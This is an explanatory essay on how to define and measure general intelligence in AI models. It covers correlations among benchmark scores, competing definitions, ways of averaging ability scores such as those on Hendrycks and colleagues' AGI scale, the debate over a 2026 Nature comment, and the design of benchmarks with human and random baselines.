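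The lab estimated in late August 2026 that the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and had probably passed average adults, but not experts, on abstract puzzles. But only 6 percent of the table had scores in it, and the lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of its ten runs put the best models below average adults on the puzzles. The estimate also predates GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. None of the four scales measures memory separately.

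### One ability or a shared cause

A general factor does not prove that one underlying ability exists. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without one. If the mind has many small independent processes, and each test draws on a large number of them, any two tests will share some processes and their scores will correlate. In another theory, mutualism, scores correlate because separate abilities help one another grow.

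The abilities of AI models have a more obvious shared cause, which is the computing power, data and work that go into them. A developer with a larger budget can buy more mathematics problems, long documents and labelled pictures, so its models will improve at reasoning, memory and vision together, even if none of these improvements helps the others. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to a "deep" one in which developers can only raise one underlying ability. It considers Claudiness modest evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

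Several findings show that shared causes matter:

- **Size.** Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies mostly stands in for model scale. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of weights, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for about 29 percent of the differences. The amount and quality of training data may account for more.
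- **Release date.** Newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent. Epoch AI gives the same warning in *Benchmark correlations*, where the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.
- **Language skill.** *DatBench* (2026) tested 27 multimodal models without showing them the pictures. In its general category, they could answer over 70 percent of the questions from the text alone. A better language model can therefore raise scores on many supposedly visual tests.

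If scale is the main shared cause, the correlations should be weaker among models of the same size. They were weaker in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), which compared 105 models with 3 billion weights each. Scores on tasks that mainly require perception had very weak or slightly negative correlations with scores on tasks that mainly require reasoning. But the study deliberately varied the mix of training data, and more text of one kind leaves less room for another. This would produce trade-offs that may be rarer among commercial models.

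Gu and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on equal numbers of examples with different content. Examples about people's intentions improved scores by 7.3 points on intention questions and 1.4 points on questions about physical changes. Examples about physical changes improved scores by 4.3 points on intention questions and 6.0 points on physical-change questions. So training can raise one ability more than another even though all the categories correlate strongly across models. Each kind of training also helped with the other kind of question, which the purely contingent explanation would not predict.

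### Predicting scores on new tests

Defenders of the general factor can reply that it is useful whatever causes it, because it predicts how models will do on tests not used to calculate it. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ruan and others reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components. The first alone accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. Using only the weaker models, they predicted how stronger ones would do on other complex tasks more accurately than predictions based on size or computing power did, so the components must contain information that those measures miss.

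Kearns's own method separates scale from ability and predicted scores on unseen tasks even better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simpler method that places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale and calculates an expected score from the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks, and reports that the expected scores match the real ones very well.

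This is good evidence that benchmark scores are related to one another. It does not show whether the cause is deep or contingent, since prediction works in both cases as long as developers keep improving everything at once. Prediction may fail for an ability that few developers train for. Epoch AI therefore proposes checking whether a test unlike anything in the training data still correlates with general capability, but outsiders do not know what the training data contain.

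The image version of Raven's matrices may be such a test. Across Haznitrama and colleagues' ten models, scores on the matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, compared with 0.86 for their full set of tests. With so few models, the true correlation for the matrices could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. But across the six models with scores on both, the matrices had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. Visual reasoning may therefore be partly separate from whatever the standard benchmarks share.

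## What an uneven profile implies for definitions and scores of general intelligence

A strong correlation among models' scores does not show that any model is generally intelligent. Whether a model counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition, and the same profile can meet one definition but not another. GPT-5 is a good test case because Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage.

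### Four definitions, one profile

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed about 70 informal definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) sets out their formal version:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

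The best argument for this definition is that it makes no reference to people. It applies equally to a thermostat, an octopus and a language model, and it sets no minimum for any particular ability. Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave out limits on computing resources, so rereading its whole context at every step doesn't lower a model's score. A gap like GPT-5's lowers the sum but doesn't disqualify the system.

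However, nobody can calculate the sum, because no general method finds the shortest program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. An uneven system's score also depends on which environments are simple to describe. Suppose a memory game takes 10 bits to describe and a planning game takes 12, so the memory game has four times the weight. A model that scores 1.0 in the memory game and 0.1 in the planning game has a weighted average of 0.82, higher than a model that scores 0.6 in both. If the description lengths are swapped, the first model's average falls to 0.28.

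François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argues that performance on tasks is not enough to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. With unlimited training data, a developer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it generalises poorly. This is the strongest argument against inferring general intelligence from a list of scores, because high scores may reflect only plentiful training data.

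By this definition, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics need as much explanation as its zero in storage. But it is hard to say what counts as experience. GPT-6 Astra with the adapted harness was more efficient than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3 if only the moves in a new game count, but people are still far more efficient if the text a model saw in training also counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a performance definition may be so loose that existing systems trivially pass, while a test of skill acquisition may be so narrow that it measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

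Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, split general intelligence into capability, which is how much an agent can do, and generality, which is how evenly it succeeds up to its limit. An assistant that can do every simple task and nothing harder is fully general but not very capable, while a savant is very capable but not very general.

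Capability and generality can both be measured by plotting an agent's success rate ψ(h) against task difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve, ∫ψ(h)dh. Generality is 1 divided by the curve's spread. The spread is small when success drops suddenly from 1 to 0 as difficulty increases, and large when the agent fails some easy tasks and solves some hard ones.

In their example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. Agent A looks more general because its scores vary little from task to task (variance 0.016), while agent B fails two tasks completely (variance 0.203). But when the problems are sorted by difficulty, B looks more general. It solves the easy problems consistently and fails the hard ones, whereas A fails at every level of difficulty and solves no problems in one of the four subject areas.

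By this definition, an uneven profile counts against a model only if it fails at tasks no harder than those it can do. That judgment depends on the measure of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow several. If difficulty means how hard people find a task, a model that repeats 15 icons perfectly but miscounts a puma's legs is extremely uneven. If it means how many steps of computation a task requires, copying a list is easy and solving a maze is hard, so a model that can copy but not plan may be quite general at a low level of difficulty.

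High generality on one set of tasks also proves little by itself. In 140 experiments from an earlier benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general, but nobody would say those programs had general intelligence.

The strictest definition of general intelligence requires human-level performance in every major faculty. The best argument for it is practical, since a system that lacks any one faculty will fail a class of mental tasks that a person could do. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, so it does not meet this definition, however good it is at mathematics.

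### How GPT-5 got 57 percent

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from CHC theory and give each a maximum of 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
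| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, and their totals say nothing about the systems of late 2026.

The zero for storage does not contradict super-human in-context memory, because the scale scores the two separately and gives no credit for either beyond the level of an educated adult. Holding text in context earns at most 2 of the 10 points for working memory, and both models got those 2 points. Remembering images and video is worth 4 points, of which GPT-5 earned 1. GPT-5's better handling of long documents raised its reading score instead of its working memory score. Even perfect recall of a million words would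 therefore earn a model at most a few points.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for relying on large contexts to make up for missing storage. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and will not work for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

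The total score depends heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities split the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20 percent each, it would score 74. The weights within each ability matter too. Planning is worth only 1 point out of 100, while speed is worth 10. GPT-5 earned the planning point, although it failed most of KidGym's hardest mazes.

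The scale also lacks a human baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which includes calculus, judging music and reciting a list after a delay. Many well-educated adults would fall short of that, so a score of 57 does not mean 57 percent of a typical graduate's score, which is unknown.

### Averages, caps and zeros

An arithmetic mean is a compensatory score, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total can mislead for this reason, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. A geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, allows much less compensation.

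| Ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All at 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Nine at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Nine at 90, one at 1 | 81 | 57 |
| Nine at 90, one at 30 | 84 | 81 |

The arithmetic mean is the same for the all-rounder in the top row and the system with a complete gap. The geometric mean differs between them, but it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. Raising the weakest ability from 0 to 1 adds 57 points, while raising it from 1 to 30 adds only another 23, so a single lucky answer on the weakest test could greatly change the overall score.

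Scores without an upper limit cause a different problem, because a very high score on one task can hide a weakness on another when the two are averaged. In OmniPlay, where 100 is the human average, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 399.2 on the hardest icon game and 87.5 on the hardest squad game. The arithmetic mean is 243 and the geometric mean is 187, both far above human level, although the model did worse than people on the squad game. Capping each score at 100 before averaging gives about 94, which correctly places the model slightly below human level across the two games.

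The cap treats a model that barely matches people as equal to one that scores four times as high. It is therefore suitable for testing whether a system can do everything people can, but not for measuring how much the system can do in total.

Below-chance scores need a lower limit as well. VITA-1.5 scored −2.5 on the icons and −49.2 on the squad game. The product of two negative scores is positive, so the model's geometric mean would be 11, as if it had beaten random play.

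*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* avoids choosing a single kind of average. It uses the generalized mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the ability scores. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls further, M(p) approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. The paper's final score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. The paper applies the formula to the ten abilities above, with an arithmetic mean for GPT-5 that is one point higher than in the latest version.

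| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| p = 0 (geometric) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| p = −1 (harmonic) | 0 | 0 |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scores zero for storage, so its geometric mean should also be 0. It is 16 because the paper replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to stop the calculation from breaking down. With the latest ability scores, replacing the zero with 0.000001 gives a geometric mean of about 10, replacing it with 0.0001 gives 15, and replacing it with 1 gives 39. In the last case, the final score rises from 24 to about 36. No memory test is precise enough to justify one of these replacements over another, so the score of 24 depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

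The paper supports its measure by noting that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10 to 18 percent depending on the version. This is weak support because the percentages have different units, and the designers of ARC-AGI-2 could have made the match closer or more distant by making the puzzles easier or harder.

A deeper problem with penalizing zeros is that the score then depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one small part of it, adapting to feedback. When *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies the geometric mean within that ability, the 70 percent falls to 19. If one kept dividing, nearly every person would eventually have a zero somewhere, and someone who cannot follow a rhythm would be scored as having no general intelligence.

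The paper's main argument for strict averaging is that the weakest component of a complex system often limits the whole. This is true of some tasks but not others. An agent managing a project for a month needs to remember what it agreed to in the first week, and skill at mathematics cannot compensate for forgetting it, but translating a letter does not require such memory. The right exponent therefore depends on how real tasks combine abilities, which cannot be determined from the ability scores alone.

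### Keeping the abilities separate

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring ten faculties separately and not calculating a total. One of them is Legg, who earlier co-wrote the definition that adds everything into one number. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

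Burnell and colleagues' framework reports a system's percentile among adults for each of ten faculties. They say a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Their example profiles are hypothetical, and they have not yet placed any real model on this scale.

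Percentiles solve the problem of the 399.2 figure, but the framework still has to average within each faculty, so someone must still choose which kind of average to use at that level. "Memory", for example, includes memory for facts, events, skills and intentions, so perfect recall of facts could hide an inability to remember yesterday's conversation.

Its standard is also harder for an individual to meet than it sounds. If people's scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about what Ilić and Gignac cite for human mental tests, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. (Each of a person's scores would behave like its own random number minus one shared by all ten, so all ten would be above the median only when the shared number was the smallest of the 11.) Burnell and colleagues write that a system behind people on one faculty clearly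 cannot match the generality of human intelligence, but about ten people in 11 would also fail that test.

The comparison is not quite fair to the framework, because being at the 45th percentile for attention is very different from having no long-term memory. Setting each faculty's minimum at the level below which people have serious trouble in everyday life would separate these cases better than the median does.

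### Whether large gaps rule out general intelligence

In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. In their view, it does not require a human way of thinking, nor does it require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

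They judge the evidence in three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discovery. They place leading models in the middle tier, which is more than anyone demands of a person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the comment at length, also reports their example of a pocket calculator, which is super-human at arithmetic but has no general intelligence. One super-human skill is therefore not enough to pass their test, and a model with nothing but a perfect memory for icons would also fail it.

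Severe amnesia provides a good argument that general intelligence does not require the ability to form new long-term memories. A person without that ability may need constant help but can still hold a conversation, follow an argument and score normally on an intelligence test. Most people would say that such a person still has general intelligence. The analogy is imperfect because the person spent years learning from experience before the amnesia, though a model also learned during training, before its first conversation.

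In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus say that the comment confuses success on benchmarks with general intelligence. They want robustness in unfamiliar situations, reliable generalisation and pursuit of goals without constant human direction. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly concludes that higher benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks do not test them all.

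Their best evidence concerns how models reach their answers. In one study they cite, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the prompt pointed out the uncertainty. So even when their ratings matched, models and people handled uncertainty differently, which would matter in a new case.

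Other parts of the reply are now outdated. It plays down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, often on obscure problems. But in September 2026, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?", OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the well-known Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The reply also cites the small economic effects of AI, which are evidence of unreliability but also depend on how quickly firms adopt new tools. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent still fails most freelance projects, but far fewer than the best agent did in 2025.

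*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that the gaps arise because models improve where training data and tests are plentiful and stall where they are scarce. Text records what people did but seldom how they noticed a mistake or changed their minds, so models learn those abilities poorly. The paper lists metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, coming up with new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence among the missing abilities.

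This list does not separate memory from reasoning. A table they adapt from other researchers puts working memory and planning together in a middle group, where AI has made partial progress. They regard the gaps as a training problem and do not claim that these rule out general intelligence. They propose recording people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, starting with a trial of about 500 hours of data before anyone spends more.

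Mineault and colleagues use a chess task to illustrate the problem. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web page for practising three positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but usually included positions that the rules of chess do not allow. Claude Code kept using the same approach after repeated feedback, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues see this as a failure by the models to monitor their own work, and accept that later models may not make the same mistake.

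Mineault and colleagues' statistical evidence is weaker. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every minute of a task, the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). This ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. Mineault and colleagues interpret the lower human ratio as a sign that people recover from errors on long tasks better than models do.

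The ratio describes the shape of the curve, not its height. In the underlying data, people complete about half of 90-minute tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks, while Anthropic's Mythos completes about half of the 16-hour tasks. If one extends both fitted curves, people overtake Mythos only on tasks of about 230 hours, where each would succeed about 1.4 percent of the time. The human figures may partly reflect people giving up, but they are not evidence that Mythos is worse than people at long tasks.

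They also say that people quickly work out the unknown rules of ARC puzzles while models struggle. The paper's current version dates from August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 made that example out of date the following month. This gap closed before anyone had carried out the proposed programme of recordings, though other gaps on the list may last longer.

### Facts and words

Much of the argument over the *Nature* comment is about what to call intelligence, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the result of every possible test. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who needed a year, so slow learning does not reduce a model's intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal, although both views would predict the same chess results.

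The argument about bodies is similar. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, but later dismiss tasks that need a body as a human-centred requirement. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, finds a related slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and suggests that the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another. A system can have general intelligence, in the sense of broad and flexible competence, without matching people at everything.

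Whether the inner process matters is partly a question of fact. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, argues that a vast table listing a reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent. No typed test could expose such a table, so the objection would concern only the meaning of "intelligent". But real models have seen a limited sample of situations, so how they produce answers affects what they will do in new ones. Marcus and colleagues' prediction that models will fail in unfamiliar conditions can therefore be tested.

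In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose avoiding the dispute over what "intelligence" means by evaluating models for generality instead. They argue that researchers can test how widely and reliably a model performs without assuming that a single hidden capacity explains its performance, or that a fixed set of tasks will always represent it. They also find that models' rankings on ARC often differ from their rankings by human preference and on everyday language tasks.

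The proposal is sensible, but it needs a better measure. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance across tasks. They then argue, correctly, that an average cannot distinguish a system that fails only easy tasks from one that fails only hard ones. To fix this, they adapt the spread from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues:

spread² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks, weighted by the model's success. Take a model that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond. It should be perfectly general, but its squared spread is 83. A model that fails half the tasks at every level up to 10 has a squared spread of 42, so by this formula the less reliable model is more general. A formula that avoids this is

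spread² = 2∫h ψ(h) dh − [∫ψ(h) dh]²

which gives 0 for the reliable model and 25 for the other.

Their case against a hidden capacity is also incomplete. They say that such a capacity adds nothing useful to evaluation, but the methods of Kearns and Epoch AI use a few hidden dimensions to predict scores on other tests. That is a reason to keep those dimensions, even if they aren't intelligence.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people. But they acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. That evidence would matter most to every side, and without it nobody can say how much a zero for long-term storage should lower the score of a model that can reread everything it needs.

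## Choosing tasks for a benchmark of general ability

A benchmark can include only a tiny sample of the tasks people can do, so what its score means depends largely on how its designers chose the sample. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about what a test is supposed to measure. For example, a maze test is a valid measure of planning only to the extent that scores depend on planning rather than eyesight or typing.

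For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent had evidence of validity, 32 percent had a human baseline, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review left out benchmarks that need audio or video, so it doesn't cover omni-modal tests such as OmniPlay.

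Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component of an ability separately and controlling for anything else a task requires. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its creators wanted to study informal reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. A scoring program could accept an expression such as 3 × (12 − 5) as an answer, so that an arithmetic mistake would not count as bad reasoning. In a game like OmniPlay's squad command, designers could first check that the model can read the map and issue a valid command. This approach requires more tests, each narrower and less like anything people do outside a test.

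### Which memory tasks to include

Most people can repeat about seven random digits, while a text file can store millions. A very high score for long exact recall therefore mostly reflects a limit of human biology. Training can raise this limit. People have learned to repeat 80 or more digits after dozens of sessions, but this more than tenfold improvement doesn't mean they became ten times as intelligent.

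Benchmark designers can check a task by writing the simplest program that could do it. A few lines of code could copy the sequence in OmniPlay's icon game, because the prompt supplies it as coordinates. If such a program beats people at a task, a model's super-human score on it is not evidence of general ability. The task can still serve as a minimum requirement, with scores capped at the human level.

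Some memory tasks do belong in the benchmark, because both people and AI agents have to remember things from one session to the next. Burnell and colleagues list several kinds of memory that a recall test misses. One is prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the occasion arises, such as buying milk when you go to the shop. They also include forgetting, which here means discarding outdated information.

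A test could combine several memory tasks. In the first session, a customer gives an assistant a delivery address and asks for a reminder about an invoice the next time they talk. In the second session, the customer changes the address. In the third, the customer orders something without mentioning an address. The assistant passes if it gives the reminder in the second session and uses the new address in the third, without anyone supplying the earlier conversations.

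Such tests are slow and expensive because human participants have to come back, and some will not. In AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues avoided this by having people and models play each game in only one session, so their results cannot show what either would remember a day later.

### Rating what each question requires

Two "reasoning" benchmarks can require quite different things. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore rate each question separately on 18 scales, using a method called ADeLe. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings had an average correlation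 of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group the questions by their level on that scale. They leave out any question that has a higher level on another scale, since the model might fail it for a different reason. They then fit a curve that falls as the demand rises, essentially

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand level and k is how steeply success falls. The model's ability is a, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

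Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more of the hardest questions would reduce that percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers test, whereas a general factor does.

These ratings help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by some of the researchers behind the ratings, the same model can score above 90 percent on a benchmark with low demands and below 15 percent on one with high demands. Both results can be correct, because a model's success rate falls as the demands rise.

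Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. It used only the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. The table compares it with a Llama model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the question. Each predictor's score is the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a question the tested model got right than to one that model got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

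| Predictions based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings had the greatest advantage on new benchmarks, where predictions are most useful, but they worked less well there for reasoning models. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The leading models now reason before they answer, so the o1 result is probably the better guide to how well the method would work today.

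Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that *Nature* published a later version of the study on 1 April 2026. Microsoft says the study's method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models like GPT-4o. That figure needs care, because in the 2025 version 0.88 was the method's score for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, and it was not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the 2025 questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71 percent accurate. Even a true accuracy of 88 percent would need to be compared with that baseline.

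ADeLe cannot yet test the contrast between memory and planning because it covers only text and has no scale for planning or for remembering events. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory an unhelpful concept for AI systems. Ying and colleagues rated games for memory and planning, so the approach can be extended.

The scales also need harder questions. Some models' estimated abilities were above 5, the top rating, so the estimates depended partly on an assumption that success falls to zero by level 20. Estimates for the much stronger models of late 2026 would depend on that assumption even more. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions to divide the hardest questions into levels from 5 to 10.

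### The human baseline

Practice can completely change the result of a comparison with people. In a test where numerals appear briefly on a screen and then vanish, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu did better than people at touching the numerals' locations in order. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) point out in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* that the chimpanzees had practised and the people had not. When they gave two people practice, both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Two people are a very small sample, but they are enough to show that the original result did not reflect a limit of human memory.

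Practice may affect human scores on language tests too. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), students scored 81 percent before training, about 90 percent after it, and 97 percent when they later labeled the full benchmark. The three scores come from different questions, and the first is based on only 20, so practice may not explain the whole increase. Still, a model that scored 88 percent would be super-human by the first score and below human level by the other two.

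Designers also have to decide what aids to allow. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, compared 134 people with an image classifier at sorting objects into classes. They used computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before, so that people could not rely on past experience. They also showed people blurred pictures of the earlier examples, because they wanted to test learning and not memory. The results for the harder objects were:

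| Percent correct | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with five examples | 72 | 80 |
| Class with one example | 70 | 37 |

The classifier was super-human with five examples and far below human level with one. Either row alone would have been misleading.

Many well-known human baselines come from very few people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models overtook the human baseline. For some of its tasks, that baseline was the majority vote of four or five people. A majority vote can be much more accurate than a typical voter. If five people are each right 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 94 percent of the time.

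How many people need to be tested depends on the claim. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is about 6 points with 12 people and 2 points with 100. Estimating percentiles requires more people, since only about one person in 100 is above the 99th percentile.

Several published checklists cover what to report:

- **Who took part.** *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends naming the population, because people from rich Western countries are over-represented both in psychology experiments and in training data.
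- **How the researchers got the score.** Under the scoring system in *BetterBench* (2024), a benchmark gets full marks for its human baseline only if its documentation explains this. It should also make clear whether the people were average or expert.
- **How the conditions differed.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires the number of participants and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and give another point of comparison.

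Cowley and colleagues add that members of the research team should not take part, and that they should run a small pilot to check whether people understand the task.

A thorough study would test beginners and practised people, each with and without notes, but that takes four groups. A smaller study can match the conditions to the claim. People should have their usual tools if the claim is that a model can do a job, and no notes if the claim is about working memory.

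### The random baseline

The random baseline depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a player has to put 15 different icons in order. If only a perfect answer counts, a guesser succeeds about once in 1.3 trillion tries. If each icon in the right position earns a point, a guesser averages 1 point out of 15, or 6.7 percent. Designers who introduce partial credit have to recalculate the baseline.

Partial credit also keeps small errors from hiding an ability. A model that gets 95 percent of additions right will get ten in a row right only 60 percent of the time, although ten additions require no more mathematical skill than one. Bean and colleagues found that 81 percent of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some answers, while 21 percent gave partial credit. But partial credit can reward useless work, such as a ten-step plan that fails because its last step is wrong. A benchmark can report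 both an exact-match score and a partial-credit score instead of choosing one.

Invalid moves need separate treatment in games, because a random agent that picks from the allowed moves never makes one. Bean and colleagues recommend allowing retries, to separate problems with the answer format from problems with the task. Designers can also run a random agent that wastes the same share of its turns as the model does. If the model still scores lower, wasted turns alone cannot explain its score. A program that repeats a single move would show how much being stuck lowers a player's score. These baselines are easy to run, since a program can play thousands of rounds.

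### Private tasks and repeated runs

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol. Researchers first test the AI system on many tasks for each of the ten faculties, then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and finally place the system within the range of human scores. Each task should target a particular ability. The set should include tasks that people find easy and tasks they find hard. It should also use several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

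The tasks should also be private, so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. But outsiders cannot check private questions. They can see the problem with FlipSet's answer key, for instance, only because its creators published examples. Burnell and colleagues therefore want an independent organisation to audit both the tasks and the results. Ying and colleagues publish 10 percent of their games and keep the rest private.

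A model can give very different answers when it repeats a task, so the protocol also requires researchers to measure this variation. With n tasks and r runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √[(T² + R² / r) / n]

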